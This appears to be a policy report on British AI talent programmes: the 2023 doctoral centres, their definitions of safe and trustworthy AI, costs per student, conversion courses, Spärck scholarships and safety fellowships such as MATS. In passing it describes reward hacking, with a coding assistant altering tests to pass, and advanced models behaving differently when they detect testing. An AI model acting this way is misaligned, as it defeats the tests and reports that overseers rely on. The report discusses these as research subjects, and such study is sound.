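Evaluation means finding out what a model can do and how it behaves, including things its developer does not want it to do. None of the 12 centres of 2023 has evaluation or alignment as its main subject, so the best British examples of doctoral training in them are individual projects inside centres that focus on other subjects.

At the Safe and Trusted AI centre, Basak Kocaoglu studies reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A programming assistant rewarded for passing tests, for instance, might learn to alter the tests. Kocaoglu is developing a logical framework for finding the loopholes that make this possible. Nathalie Kirch and Israel Mason-Williams, also at the centre, work on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine the calculations inside a neural network. The centre's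 public grant may not pay for all of this work, because the centre also admits "aligned" students, who share the training but are funded from elsewhere (STAI CDT, *Apply Now* (2025)).

Richard Willis, another student at the centre, was due to move to a postdoctoral post on a project about evaluating cooperative behaviour, funded with public money from the AI Security Institute, according to STAI CDT. The centre that trained him was designed around older methods, so his example, though only one case, counts against the view that broad safety training is useless for advanced models.

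### The European and American lists

Officials can borrow an authoritative definition of trustworthy AI. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which sets out seven requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed seven characteristics in its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, a month before UKRI's deadline for outline bids.

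| Subject | UKRI's suggested headings | EU requirements | NIST characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment | Fairness; inclusivity | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Personal data | Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Working correctly | Reliability | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Avoiding physical and other harm | None | Technical robustness and safety | Safe |
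| Resisting attack | None | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient |
| Openness | Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Answering for results | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Human control | None | Human agency and oversight | None |
| Wider effects | None | Societal and environmental well-being | None |

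The biggest gap is in UKRI's column, where a university could have followed all six headings without teaching safety or security as such, although UKRI said that bidders could add to them. NIST separates safety from reliability, which is useful for teaching. A lift that stops between floors whenever a sensor fails, for example, is unreliable but may be safe. Only the European experts made human oversight a separate requirement.

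Both lists describe properties of a finished system, so officials still have to decide what students should be able to do. Teaching "reliability" could mean one lecture on error rates, or four years spent working out why a model fails on scans from a different hospital. The lists also predate most public work on the dangers that ministers discussed at Seoul, such as biological weapons and deceptive models. NIST added weapons information to its list of risks in a July 2024 supplement on generative AI. A year later, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These later documents are a better starting point for a course on advanced models.

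A borrowed list can also change for political reasons. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's framework. A university that based its curriculum on the framework would have to decide whether to adopt the revision.

### Sorting the 12 centres of 2023

Judging by the titles UKRI announced, three of the 12 centres appear to be about safety or trust. York's is about safety assurance, Edinburgh's language centre is "responsible and trustworthy", and the robotics centre led by Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh is "dependable and deployable". Their published aims differ more than their titles do.

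York's PhD programme is the clear case, because every thesis has to concern the safety of AI. In December 2023 the university called it the UK's "first and only" multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to this subject (University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023)). The King's and Imperial centre was four years older, so the claim depends on the words "multidisciplinary" and "solely".

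Heriot-Watt's centre comes close to counting as training in safe and trustworthy AI. Its directors observed that most of the AI now used in robots was not designed with safety in mind, and they wanted graduates who could build robots that are safe in homes and on construction sites. Students can test their work in a mock home or on a rugged imitation of the moon's surface. But the bid had business productivity as a second theme, so some theses may be mainly about getting robots into use. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, a co-director, treats the two as connected, arguing in the University of Edinburgh's *UKRI announces funding for three new CDTs in artificial intelligence* that safety becomes more critical as widespread deployment becomes feasible.

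Edinburgh's language centre is closer to advanced models than any of the other centres, because it studies the technology behind ChatGPT and its partners include Google, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Its stated concerns are biased data, the ethics of using people's language, and applications that reduce people's control over their own lives. It plans to train designers and legal researchers as well as computer scientists. This is research into responsible AI, and some of it may well be safety research, but the bid's summary contains nothing about dangerous capabilities or deception.

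The other nine titles also need checking. Lincoln's farming centre has "understandable" in its name, and its bid promised AI whose decisions farmers can understand and therefore trust. It also gives each student a carbon budget for the doctorate, but its main purpose is to improve farming. Manchester's centre aims to speed up discoveries in astronomy, engineering biology and materials science (University of Manchester, *University to train next generation of AI researchers*). At Bristol, students work in groups on problems set by partner organisations (University of Bristol, *Foundation Year information*).

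| Lead university | Main subject | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| York | Safety of autonomous systems over their working life | Safety research |
| Heriot-Watt | Dependable robots | Mostly safety research |
| Edinburgh | Responsible language technology | Responsible AI research |
| Northumbria | AI centred on citizens | Responsible AI research, on a generous reading |
| Surrey | Inclusive digital media | Responsible AI research, on a generous reading |
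| Lincoln | Farming and food | AI applied to a field |
| Manchester | Scientific discovery and complex systems | AI applied to a field |
| Bristol | AI for practical problems | AI applied to a field |
| Imperial | Digital healthcare | AI applied to a field |
| Edinburgh | Biomedical innovation | AI applied to a field |
| Oxford | The environment | AI applied to a field |
| Southampton | Sustainability | AI applied to a field |

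The total depends heavily on the definition. UKRI expected at least 50 students per centre, so a minister who counts everyone with responsible AI training can report about 600 people and £117 million. Counting only the three centres with safety or trust in their titles gives about 160 people. York and Heriot-Watt together have about 110. York alone has 60, and its funding would be about £10 million if it received an average award. Counting only centres devoted to advanced models gives zero.

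Counting by centre is also crude, because students at the same centre work on very different topics. Of 12 students whose topics the Safe and Trusted AI centre lists together, three work on interpretability or reward hacking. Another is developing models to predict crime in London, and one is using language models to mark students' work. Counting by thesis topic would be fairer, and easy to do because universities already record every thesis title.

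The sorting might have looked different if King's had won its bid with Imperial for a centre in "safe, trusted and responsible" AI (STaR-AI). The bid was one of 32 that UKRI invited to the full stage. Six of the 32 had safety, trust, responsibility or dependability in their titles, and UKRI funded three of those six and nine of the other 26. Bids in this area therefore did slightly better than the rest, but a large group of safety centres was unlikely because UKRI had said that it would balance its choices across the priority areas.

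UKRI declined to fund STaR-AI, but at least some of the training has gone ahead, probably on a smaller scale. King's College London now runs it as a "King's Prize Doctoral Programme", with staff from informatics, digital humanities and law, and lists it among its funded PhD routes for 2027/28. The name suggests that the university pays, though King's does not name a funder or say how many places there are.

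### How broad the definition should be

The case for a broad definition is that most AI systems do harm in applied settings, where few engineers are safety specialists. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model may work badly for patients from a group that was rare in its training data. The engineer who builds the model is best placed to notice, and is far more likely to come from a centre for digital health than from York. If only specialists learn about safety, they will often arrive after the important decisions, when changes are expensive. Teaching 600 people for a few weeks could easily prevent more of this kind of harm than four years of research by 60.

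Critics of broad definitions can accept all of this and still object to how governments use them. Learning to measure unfairness in a lending model does not teach a student to test whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves better when it detects a test, but governments can describe both skills as "safe and trustworthy AI" in a press release. UKRI's announcement of the 12 centres mentioned the Bletchley Park summit under the heading "Responsible and trustworthy AI". The summit was about the most advanced models, so a reader could easily have concluded that the £117 million was for addressing the risks on its agenda.

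The disagreement is largely about how well skills transfer to work on advanced models. Some skills clearly do, such as recognising unfamiliar inputs, which matters for both a medical scanner and a chatbot. The AI Security Institute has also published work on adapting safety cases to advanced models. Other skills transfer badly because established methods assume that a system behaves in use as it did in testing. That assumption fails for an advanced model that can tell testing from use, and running more ordinary tests will not solve the problem. People who work on this problem need access to such models and supervisors who study them, which a general course in responsible AI does not provide.

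A government can keep the broad teaching and report it honestly by publishing separate figures for students who took the course, students whose own research is about safety, and students who work on advanced models. The last figure might be embarrassingly small at first, but it is the one a safety institute would need to plan its recruitment.

The definition also has to remain useful as AI changes. UKRI's outline deadline fell three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the final cohort will start in 2028. York sensibly fixes only the broad themes in advance and settles each student's project after offering a place, so its last students can work on systems that nobody had built when UKRI wrote the call.

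## Setting up a doctoral centre

UKRI chose its 12 AI doctoral centres through an eight-month competition between universities, from the deadline for outline bids in February 2023 to the announcement in October. Training the students takes far longer, and by December 2026 none of them had been enrolled long enough to finish.

### How UKRI chose the centres

Universities first had to show that their idea fitted at least one of seven priority areas: scientific research, health, environment and energy, farming and food, defence and security, the creative industries, and responsible and trustworthy AI. UKRI also asked them to show that the country needed people trained in that area and that those people would benefit from training as a cohort. Proposals on the mathematical foundations of AI, with no clear application to a priority area, had to go to a separate competition.

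Each university could lead at most two bids, though it could join any number as a partner. The limit gives the judges fewer bids to assess, but it makes each university choose between its departments before outside experts see their ideas. A small group working on AI safety could easily lose out to a large medical school, and UKRI would never learn that the group had wanted to bid.

A panel of academics, training managers and people from organisations that use research judged the outlines over two days in April 2023. They gave equal weight to how well a bid fitted the call, how the centre would manage and look after its students, and how it would train them. UKRI then considered the balance of subjects and invited 32 bids to the next stage.

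A full bid consisted of a ten-page case and supporting documents, including a letter from each partner stating what it would contribute. The university had to underwrite these contributions. UKRI (2023) told bidders at a webinar in May that a basic version of the centre had to be able to run even if the partners' contributions never arrived.

In September one panel read the bids and sent comments to the applicants, and about two weeks later other panels interviewed the applicants. UKRI did not ask outside specialists for written reviews. This probably saved months, but it made the result depend more on who sat on the panels. In 2023 far fewer academics could have judged a bid on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities than a bid on medical imaging.

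The panels used five equally weighted criteria:

- **Student training:** the shared activities of the cohort, the taught courses, responsible research and preparation for different careers.
- **Research environment:** the supervisors, facilities and partners.
- **Added value:** what the centre would contribute to the country's skills, and whether it would lead its field.
- **Research culture:** equal opportunity, student wellbeing and the careers of the centre's own staff.
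- **Resources and management:** the leadership team, independent advice, value for money and plans to raise more from partners.

Each panel ranked its bids and sorted them into bands of similar quality, and UKRI compared the bands across panels. It then balanced the subjects again before an advisory board approved the result. Balancing lets a funder pass over a slightly better bid to avoid ending up with five centres for health, but it does not ensure that every subject gets a centre. UKRI did not promise one for each priority area, and none of the 12 winning titles mentions defence or security. An official who needs people in a particular subject would do better to reserve money for it at the start.

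### The rules a centre must follow

Each award lasts 102 months because UKRI allows six months for preparation, the fifth cohort starts four years after the first, and that cohort then needs another four years.

A centre needs 20 to 40 supervisors, most of them with international reputations and experience of supervising doctorates. A centre with four cohorts has about 40 students, so each supervisor has one or two at a time, or two to four if every student has two supervisors. UKRI (2023) told bidders in January that this range was a minimum and that universities could combine to reach it. The rule protects students but favours established subjects. Probably no British university had 20 experienced supervisors in the alignment or evaluation of advanced models in 2023, which may help to explain why none of the 12 centres specialises in either field.

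Every student takes assessed courses, which can cover anything from software engineering to starting a company. UKRI did not set a required number of hours. Some centres put most of the teaching into a first year that resembles a master's degree, while others spread it over the doctorate. Students must also have a chance to gain experience beyond their own project, for example in a company or a laboratory abroad.

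UKRI does not pay for supervisors' time on students' projects, for buildings or for general university overheads. It must cover at least half the cost of each student it funds over the four years as a whole, so a company could pay for two years and UKRI for the other two.

At most 30% of each cohort can be international students, or three in a cohort of ten. UKRI pays their fees only up to the lower rate charged to British students, so the university has to waive the difference or find it elsewhere, possibly from the students themselves. These rules are a reasonable way to build domestic skills, but they are awkward for a safety programme that wants a few exceptional people from any country.

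### What a student costs

Dividing £117 million among 12 centres gives an average of £9.75 million per centre. With 50 students in each, that is £195,000 of public money per student. The student personally receives much less. At the minimum rates for 2023–24, a stipend of £18,622 and a fee of £4,712 add up to about £93,000 over four years. The rest covers research costs, staff, courses, inflation and any stipends above the minimum.

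£195,000 per student is probably too high, because 50 students per centre is a minimum and York plans 60. If the 16 older centres train 1,000 of the 1,900 students that Donelan expected from both rounds, the 12 newer ones will train up to 900. With 900 students, the public cost would be £130,000 per student.

The £110 million of leverage that UKRI announced adds £183,000 per student if there are 600 students, which brings the total to £378,000. But the £110 million includes help in kind, such as the use of facilities, and each partner decides what its own contribution is worth. A company might record £10,000 for lending an engineer for ten days. Students may learn a lot from the engineer, but the centre cannot use that £10,000 to pay stipends.

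UKRI had expected much less than the announced leverage of 94%. It told bidders that earlier doctoral centres had typically attracted outside funding worth 20% to 40% of the public sum, and that it had used these figures in its business case. On £117 million, that would be £23 million to £47 million. The gap may exist because the lower range counts mainly cash. A government that publishes a leverage figure should say how much of it is cash.

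The previous round looks almost twice as cheap per student, going by the totals in UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*.

| | 2018 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | £100 million | £117 million |
| Centres | 16 | 12 |
| Public money per centre | £6.25 million | £9.75 million |
| Students | About 1,000 expected | At least 600 |
| Public money per student | About £100,000 | Up to £195,000 |
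| Leverage announced | £101 million | £110 million |
| Public money and leverage per student | About £201,000 | Up to £378,000 |

Most of the difference may come from how UKRI counted. The 1,000 students are an expected total, while the 600 are a minimum. The older centres had minimums too. One at Bristol planned for at least 50 students over five cohorts, according to the University of Bristol's *University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence*. If all 16 centres had trained only 50 students each, the 2018 round would have cost £125,000 per student.

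Prices also rose. The minimum stipend was £15,009 when the older centres opened in 2019 and had risen 24% by 2023–24. In 2023 UKRI asked bidders to leave out future inflation and then added an allowance for it (indexation), so the £117 million includes stipend increases for future students. If every cost had risen in line with stipends, the 2018 figure of £100,000 would have become £124,000. That is close to the more generous 2023 estimate of £130,000, so the real cost of a student may hardly have changed.

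Part-funding makes the comparison harder still. Suppose a studentship costs £100,000. A centre with £5 million of public money for studentships can fund 50 students in full, or 100 if partners pay half. Partner funding halves the public cost per student, but each student still costs the same to train. A fairer measure would count each student by the share of the cost that the public pays, so two half-funded students would count as one.

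### How centres go wrong

UKRI (2022) brought together representatives of the 16 existing centres on 14 July 2022, four days before ministers published the plan that listed the £117 million. It wanted to learn from the centres' mistakes before it wrote the next call, and the representatives discussed them frankly.

Several of the directors' complaints concerned staff. A centre depends on its manager, who has a demanding job with little prospect of promotion, so managers often leave and take their knowledge with them. They advised hiring the best manager available and appointing other people to deal with companies and student welfare. UKRI acted on some of this in 2023, when it allowed bidders to name the manager as a co-investigator, a status that usually belongs to academics, and made staff careers part of the assessment.

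Supervision was a subtler problem, because academics attached to a centre were often unfamiliar with cohort training or unconvinced by it. This is understandable, since UKRI does not pay for their time and a student in a shared course is not producing research. Many students also lost enthusiasm for the wider training because they wanted to publish. Where the first year resembled a master's degree, some students treated it as extra education before the real doctorate. Some centres responded by cutting lectures and turning research activities, such as a group that meets to discuss new papers, into assessed courses. The directors also considered an induction for supervisors, which would cost very little.

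Companies failed to keep promises they had made at the start, and the centres had no way to enforce them. Placements were hard to arrange because of disputes over who would own the results and because students did not want to interrupt their research. The 2023 underwriting rule moves the financial risk to the university, but the university cannot replace a hospital's data or a company's engineers.

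Someone at the meeting also warned that inflation would force centres with fixed budgets to take fewer students, and called the hope that universities would raise the rest of the money "false optimism". Indexation deals with inflation, but the Treasury still expected the new centres to bring in significant funding from other sources.

Low stipends make places harder to fill. The minimum for 2025–26 was £20,780 tax-free, roughly what a full-time worker on the minimum wage takes home. A graduate who could earn £50,000 as a software engineer gives up about £75,000 in take-home pay over four years. UKRI lets centres pay more if they can justify it. An extra £5,000 a year for all 50 students would cost £1 million in total, about a tenth of an average award. That may be good value if the alternative is empty places, since the centre has to pay its manager whether it admits ten students or six.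 The limit on international students also prevents a centre from making up a domestic shortage by recruiting more students from abroad. Officials should therefore publish the number of places filled each year alongside the number planned.

Computing power is the weakest part of the British design. UKRI would not pay for any item of equipment over £10,000, or for cheaper items that a centre meant to combine into one above that limit. A single top-end AI processor cost more than that in 2023. Centres can charge for access to shared facilities, but otherwise rely on what their universities and partners already own. Some students can therefore run experiments that others of equal ability cannot, because their university has a generous technology company as a partner.

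Students now need access to AI models as well, and many pay for it themselves. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 young mathematicians. About 17% were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, according to a Chinese account of the survey, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). That is close to a tenth of the minimum British doctoral stipend. A centre could include these subscriptions in its research costs, and would spend much less on them than on conferences and travel.

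No centre could match what AI companies spend on AI use by their researchers. By August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At that rate, the entire £195,000 in funding for a British student would last about two years.

### Graduating into automated research

The first cohort should finish in autumn 2028, just as the fifth and last one starts. OpenAI aims to have built an automated AI researcher by March of that year. If it succeeds on time, the centres' first graduates will look for work, and their last students will start training in AI research, about six months after a machine can do that research.

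Company targets can slip, but OpenAI says it has met an earlier one, to build an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own) for every day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by the autumn, agents were completing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided. They did best at monitoring model training and failed at three-quarters of the tasks in one kind of complex programming.

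A first-year doctoral student typically repeats someone else's experiment, fixes the code and monitors long runs. Students do much of their learning through these tasks, and gradually find out which results to trust. Supervisors put up with their slow progress partly because the work is useful. If an AI agent can do it overnight, a supervisor has less reason to give it to a student.

Planning also goes out of date. At the 2022 meeting, the directors discussed which skills Britain would need over the next five, ten and fifteen years. UKRI listed quantum AI, energy-efficient AI and knowledge of regulation among the future needs, but did not mention testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than five months later. The directors were experts in the field, and there is no reason to think another group would have done much better.

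Mathematics may show what happens to students when AI catches up with their subject quickly. Almost 70% of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and only 9% had become more likely to. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their plans, but only 8% had decided to.

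Most respondents were in the United States, and because the survey was voluntary, worried students may have been more likely to answer. The figures describe intentions, which may change. Students who leave universities can still do research, and a government that wants staff for a safety institute might welcome mathematicians who no longer expect an academic career. The drop in motivation is more worrying, because discouraged students are unlikely to do good work anywhere.

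Some respondents had also stopped talking about unfinished work because they feared colleagues would use AI to solve the problem first, and one described a visitor who had done so. Cohort training relies on students telling each other what they are stuck on. A centre that rewards students mainly for being first to publish may discourage them from doing this.

### Whether judgement lasts longer than technique

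Defenders of the doctorate reply that it has always mainly taught students how to do research, rather than any particular technique. A student spends four years on an unanswered question, and learns to choose problems, doubt her own results and defend them before experts. These habits should still be useful when the tools change. RAND Europe's *Exploring the value of engineering and physical sciences doctorates*, which drew on a literature review and focus groups, gives this view some support. The publicly funded doctoral students in the focus groups thought the doctorate had given them different skills from their earlier degrees, useful in any career. But people who have chosen a doctorate are likely to think well of it, and these students spoke before AI agents could do much research.

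In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of the MIT mathematics department, make the argument on the assumption that those agents exist. They expect AI to produce a great many new theorems, but argue that people will still have to decide which questions matter, and understand and explain the answers. They want universities to judge young researchers less by published papers and more by talks, oral examinations and work with other people. A paper used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, but it is much weaker evidence now that a model can write one within an hour.

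They concede that AI may eventually become better than people at choosing questions too. OpenAI's figures suggest that this had not happened by August 2026. High-level planning was a tiny part of its agents' output, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. A student who starts in 2028 cannot assume that either will still be true in 2032.

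The case for independent judgement is stronger in safety than in most subjects. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will also work on alignment. Governments already need people who can check a developer's safety tests. They would still need them if AI ran the tests better than people could, because the tests are meant to help decide whether to trust AI.

It is still unclear how people acquire such judgement. If it comes from years of routine work, as it did for most of today's supervisors, then students who hand that work to agents may never develop it, and a doctorate will protect them less than its defenders think. If students can learn it by checking and criticising agents' work, they might learn faster than before, since they would see many more experiments. Nobody has yet trained a full cohort this way. A centre could hedge by having students do some early projects without AI, then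 giving them agent-written research with hidden errors to find, and examining them in person on both.

### German, American and South Korean designs

Germany opened three Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in AI in 2022, led from Munich, Darmstadt and Dresden. Like the British centres, they add shared courses and contact with companies to individual research, but they also admit master's students, so a school can get to know students before offering them a doctoral place. The Munich school is devoted to reliable AI, including safety and security. The German Academic Exchange Service runs the programme, which has attracting students from abroad as one of its main aims, whereas the British centres limit such students to 30%.

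In Germany, doctoral researchers in computer science are often university employees. A full-time post on the usual public pay scale paid about €55,000 a year before tax in 2025, which even after deductions was well above a British stipend. Higher pay makes each place more expensive, but it reduces the income that someone who could work in industry gives up.

The United States gives some of its money directly to students. The National Science Foundation's 2025 graduate fellowship competition offered three years of support at $53,000 a year, with $37,000 as a stipend and $16,000 for the university. The total is $159,000, and the student has to find other funding for the rest of the doctorate. Fellows choose their own university and can follow a new subject to wherever the best supervisors are, so officials do not have to predict which university will be good at evaluating AI models in five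 years. But a fellowship does not create a cohort or any shared training, and a student whose supervisor neglects her has no centre to turn to.

South Korea began setting up AI graduate schools in 2019, starting with the science and technology university KAIST, Korea University and Sungkyunkwan University, and had ten within about two years. The government offered each school up to 19 billion won, roughly £10 million, over ten years. That is close to the average British award, but the Korean schools also teach many master's students and spend much of the money on building a department with its own professors. Comparing the cost per student in the two countries would therefore be of little use.

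The South Korean government also planned to commit the money in stages. Each school would be funded for five years, then for three more and a final two if it passed its reviews. This is harder on universities, which must hire professors without knowing whether the grant will continue, but it lets officials change course. UKRI could have done something similar by guaranteeing three cohorts in 2023 and deciding on the other two in 2026. Students already enrolled would have kept their funding, and UKRI could have offered the last 240 or so places to whichever universities were by then best at the subjects it needed.

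## Master's scholarships, conversion courses and short fellowships

A master's degree takes a year and a short research fellowship about three months, so officials who fund them can change direction much sooner than with a doctoral centre. Conversion courses prepare graduates of other subjects, many already in work, for jobs in data and AI. The Spärck scholarships go to a small number of master's students who the government hopes will lead the field. Charities run safety fellowships for people who can already program or do research and want to move into AI safety.

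### England's conversion courses

The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, ran the conversion programme for the government. The regulator's *Postgraduate conversion courses in data science and artificial intelligence* gives the total cost as £29.9 million between April 2020 and March 2025. The first phase consisted of £3.5 million to develop courses and £10 million for 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each, according to Mellors-Bourne (2024) of the Careers Research & Advisory Centre (CRAC), the charity that evaluated the programme. The £26 million that ministers quoted for 2,600 scholarships therefore covers only the awards.

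Universities had planned for 2,500 students in the first phase and enrolled 7,604. But the share of students from the UK fell from 56% in the 2020–21 intakes to 14% two years later. By then, just under half of the scholarships were going to UK students, because demand in the UK had been too low to fill them. The programme was meant to supply the British workforce, but it was teaching mostly students from abroad, many of whom might have come anyway. For the second phase, officials limited the scholarships to UK residents.

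CRAC's latest findings are in the Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026). In the second phase, 31 universities and colleges awarded 1,578 of a planned 1,635 scholarships and enrolled at least 8,710 students. Universities first reported 5,350 students for 2023–24, but their official student records showed 4,250, excluding three institutions with poor data. The figure for 2024–25 still relies on what universities reported, so it may fall too, and 8,710 is not a firm minimum.

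The evaluation's best feature is a comparison group of about 4,750 students on similar master's courses outside the programme. The figures are for students who started in 2023–24.

| | Scholarship holders | Other students on funded courses | Students on comparison courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | 36% | 33% |
| Declared a disability | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| Black (UK residents only) | 37% | 15% | 14% |
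| First degree in an unrelated or distant subject (UK residents only) | 79% | 64% | 37% |

CRAC concluded that the programme had made the student body more diverse. In the first three rows, almost all of the difference comes from the scholarship holders, whom universities selected partly for these characteristics. The courses seem to have made a difference only in the last row, and CRAC's "non-STEM" category includes economics, whose graduates may already know a good deal of statistics. The comparison also cannot show how many scholars would have enrolled without the money.

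There is less evidence on jobs. CRAC received 239 usable replies from students who started full-time in 2023–24, about 7% of that group, and scholarship holders were heavily over-represented. Of those who replied, 29% had a new job or an offer of one, 12% had started a doctorate, 13% had stayed in their old job and 46% were still looking. Among UK nationals, 53% had found a new job, received an offer or started a doctorate, compared with 32% of other respondents.

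In the first phase, 45% of respondents had found a new job within about two months of finishing. The drop to 29% may be partly due to who answered, but it could also reflect a weaker job market for beginners. Officials should find out why the figure fell before paying for more places.

### Why companies paid for so few scholarships

ITPro's *UK gov funnels a further £23 million into AI scholarships* reported that ministers wanted companies to match the public money. The Office for Students hired a recruitment company, Group GTI, for two years to find employers who would share the cost. In spring 2024 universities expected 26 industry scholarships, and by September the Office for Students had said publicly that industry partners had co-funded 26. Some of those pledges later fell through, and the universities' final reports listed 12 industry scholarships, about one for every 130 that the government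 funded.

In-kind support, such as mentoring and placements, was worth £5.49 million, also below the forecast of £6.7 million. Of the students surveyed, 53% were dissatisfied with their opportunities to engage with industry, although 84% were satisfied with their course overall.

Companies' fear of poaching probably explains much of this, since a conversion course teaches skills that any employer can use. Most of the few universities that expected to keep their industry funding ran courses closely matched to one company's work, or had companies paying part of the cost for several students. Officials should not count on industry money when they budget for general courses.

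Government scholarships ended in 2024–25, as planned. Most universities expect to keep the courses because enough students pay their own fees. Some are adding online and part-time versions. Hardly any expect to replace the scholarships. Many will offer none, a minority might fund one or two, and smaller fee discounts are more likely. Several universities warned CRAC that their intakes might become less diverse as a result.

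The programme therefore seems to have started courses that can survive without it, but it did not create a lasting source of funding for the students it most wanted to reach. A government that wants to reach those students will have to keep paying for their scholarships. At £10,000 each, 800 scholarships a year would cost £8 million.

### The Spärck scholarships

The UK's newer master's scheme is more generous but much smaller. In *Top talent backed with master's funding* (June 2025), the government promised £17.2 million for "at least 100" students at nine universities and compared the awards to the Rhodes and Fulbright scholarships. Ministers named them after Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist whose work underlies modern search engines.

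Dividing £17.2 million by 100 students gives £172,000 each, which is implausibly high for a one-year degree. The University of Cambridge said that the programme would enrol 100 scholars over its first four years, which supports dividing by 100. But UCL's *Spärck AI Scholarship* offered up to 100 places across the nine universities in 2026–27 alone.

A notice to potential suppliers, UKRI's *CyberFirst/TechFirst undergraduate scholarship, and Spärck AI scholarship programme* (2025), probably explains the difference. UKRI planned a first cohort of 70 to 80 students, followed by three of up to 100 each, which makes 370 to 380 scholars if every later place is filled. Each costs the government £21,000 to £24,000 in stipend and about £20,000 in fees, and the university covers any remaining fee. The total is between £15.2 million and £16.7 million. UKRI does not say that the £17.2 million covers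 all four cohorts, but they would use most of it, leaving a little for administration and events. If it does, the cost is about £46,000 per scholar, and Cambridge's figure was either a mistake or an earlier plan.

The scheme is open to students from any country, and a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), presented it as a way to attract talent from abroad. The terms for overseas students vary. Imperial College London's *Spärck AI Scholarships* offered eight awards covering fees only at the home rate, which, read literally, means an overseas student would have to pay the rest.

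### How universities chose the first scholars

For the first year each university ran its own selection, though the University of Southampton's *Spärck AI Scholarship programme opens for applications* (2026) mentions hopes of a central process for the second. The criteria that Imperial published are typical: curiosity, comfort with ambiguity, communication, teamwork, leadership potential and a wish to contribute to AI in the UK. How universities judged these qualities differed a great deal:

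- Cambridge considered everyone who had applied in time to one of six eligible courses, and asked only shortlisted candidates for more information, according to the University of Cambridge's *Spärck AI scholarship*.
- Bristol wanted six personal statements, an essay and a reference before it decided whom to interview, according to the University of Bristol's *Spärck AI scholarship*.
- Edinburgh's business school, which had two awards, ranked candidates by how many of eight criteria they met. High academic achievement was one. The others included being a woman, having a disability and coming from a low-income family, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School's *Spärck AI Scholarship*.

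Cambridge said that scholars would come from the top 1% of AI talent worldwide. Edinburgh's published rule would rank an outstanding student who met only the academic criterion below an applicant with ordinary marks who met two of the others, at least until the interview. Either aim is defensible, but a scheme that pursues both under one name will be hard to evaluate. A central process would at least require officials to choose between the two aims.

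None of these criteria concerns safety. Courses range from computing with security and reliability at Imperial to ethics and algorithms at Cambridge and data science and sport at Newcastle. Newcastle University's *Spärck AI Scholarships live* (2026) lists 13 options there. The clearest link to safety is the promise of placements at the AI Security Institute, alongside companies such as Darktrace and Faculty. That promise is weaker than it sounded, because scholars can apply for a placement towards the end of the course but are not guaranteed one. Ministers have not set a number of placements at the institute, though ten a year would make the scheme a modest source of safety staff.

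The first cohort of Spärck AI scholars was due to start in October 2026, after a two-day launch event in Manchester with ministers, companies and a hackathon, according to UKRI's *AI Spärck Scholarship Launch Event*. UKRI also pays the training company QA £2.36 million to look after these scholars and those on a much larger undergraduate scheme, according to its *TechFirst undergraduate and Spärck AI scholarships*. The first scholars will graduate in 2027, so nobody knows yet what jobs they will take.

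### Safety fellowships run by charities

MATS, originally called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the best-known short fellowship in AI safety. It began in late 2021 and places fellows with experienced researchers, mainly in Berkeley and London. Each fellow works on a research project for about three months, and many then receive funding to continue for another six to twelve months. In 2026 MATS advertised a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, about £20,000 in total. Housing, office space and staff are additional costs.

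The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, a smaller British equivalent, lasts ten weeks and pays £10,000 (Saeed, 2026, *Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship Winter 2027*). That is £1,000 a week, two and a half times the weekly rate of the minimum doctoral stipend for 2025–26.

At MATS, mentors largely choose their own fellows, and some set demanding tests. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has asked applicants to spend up to 20 hours on a small research problem of their own choosing and write up the results. This is a good way to find people who will do well, and it also means the successful applicants could already do some research before the fellowship.

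Donors pay for most of this work. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has been the largest funder of MATS. Governments contribute mainly by providing people. For example, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have served as mentors. Few governments, if any, seem to have copied the model outright, although it would be easy to do. The Spärck placements come closest in Britain, but they are an optional extra to a taught degree.

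### Whether three months can replace four years

Supporters of these fellowships argue that a few months of mentored research produce safety researchers far more cheaply than a doctorate. Their best evidence is the work former fellows go on to do. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, reported on a search of online profiles that covered 242 of the 292 people who had finished the programme before that year. About 80% were working on AI safety and 10% on making AI more capable.

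In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, from 2024, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but more than a third of them were working independently, often on short grants. Neither study followed applicants who narrowly missed a place. People who spend 20 hours on an application already want to work in safety, and some would have entered the field without MATS.

| Route | Length | Main cost per person |
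|---|---|---|
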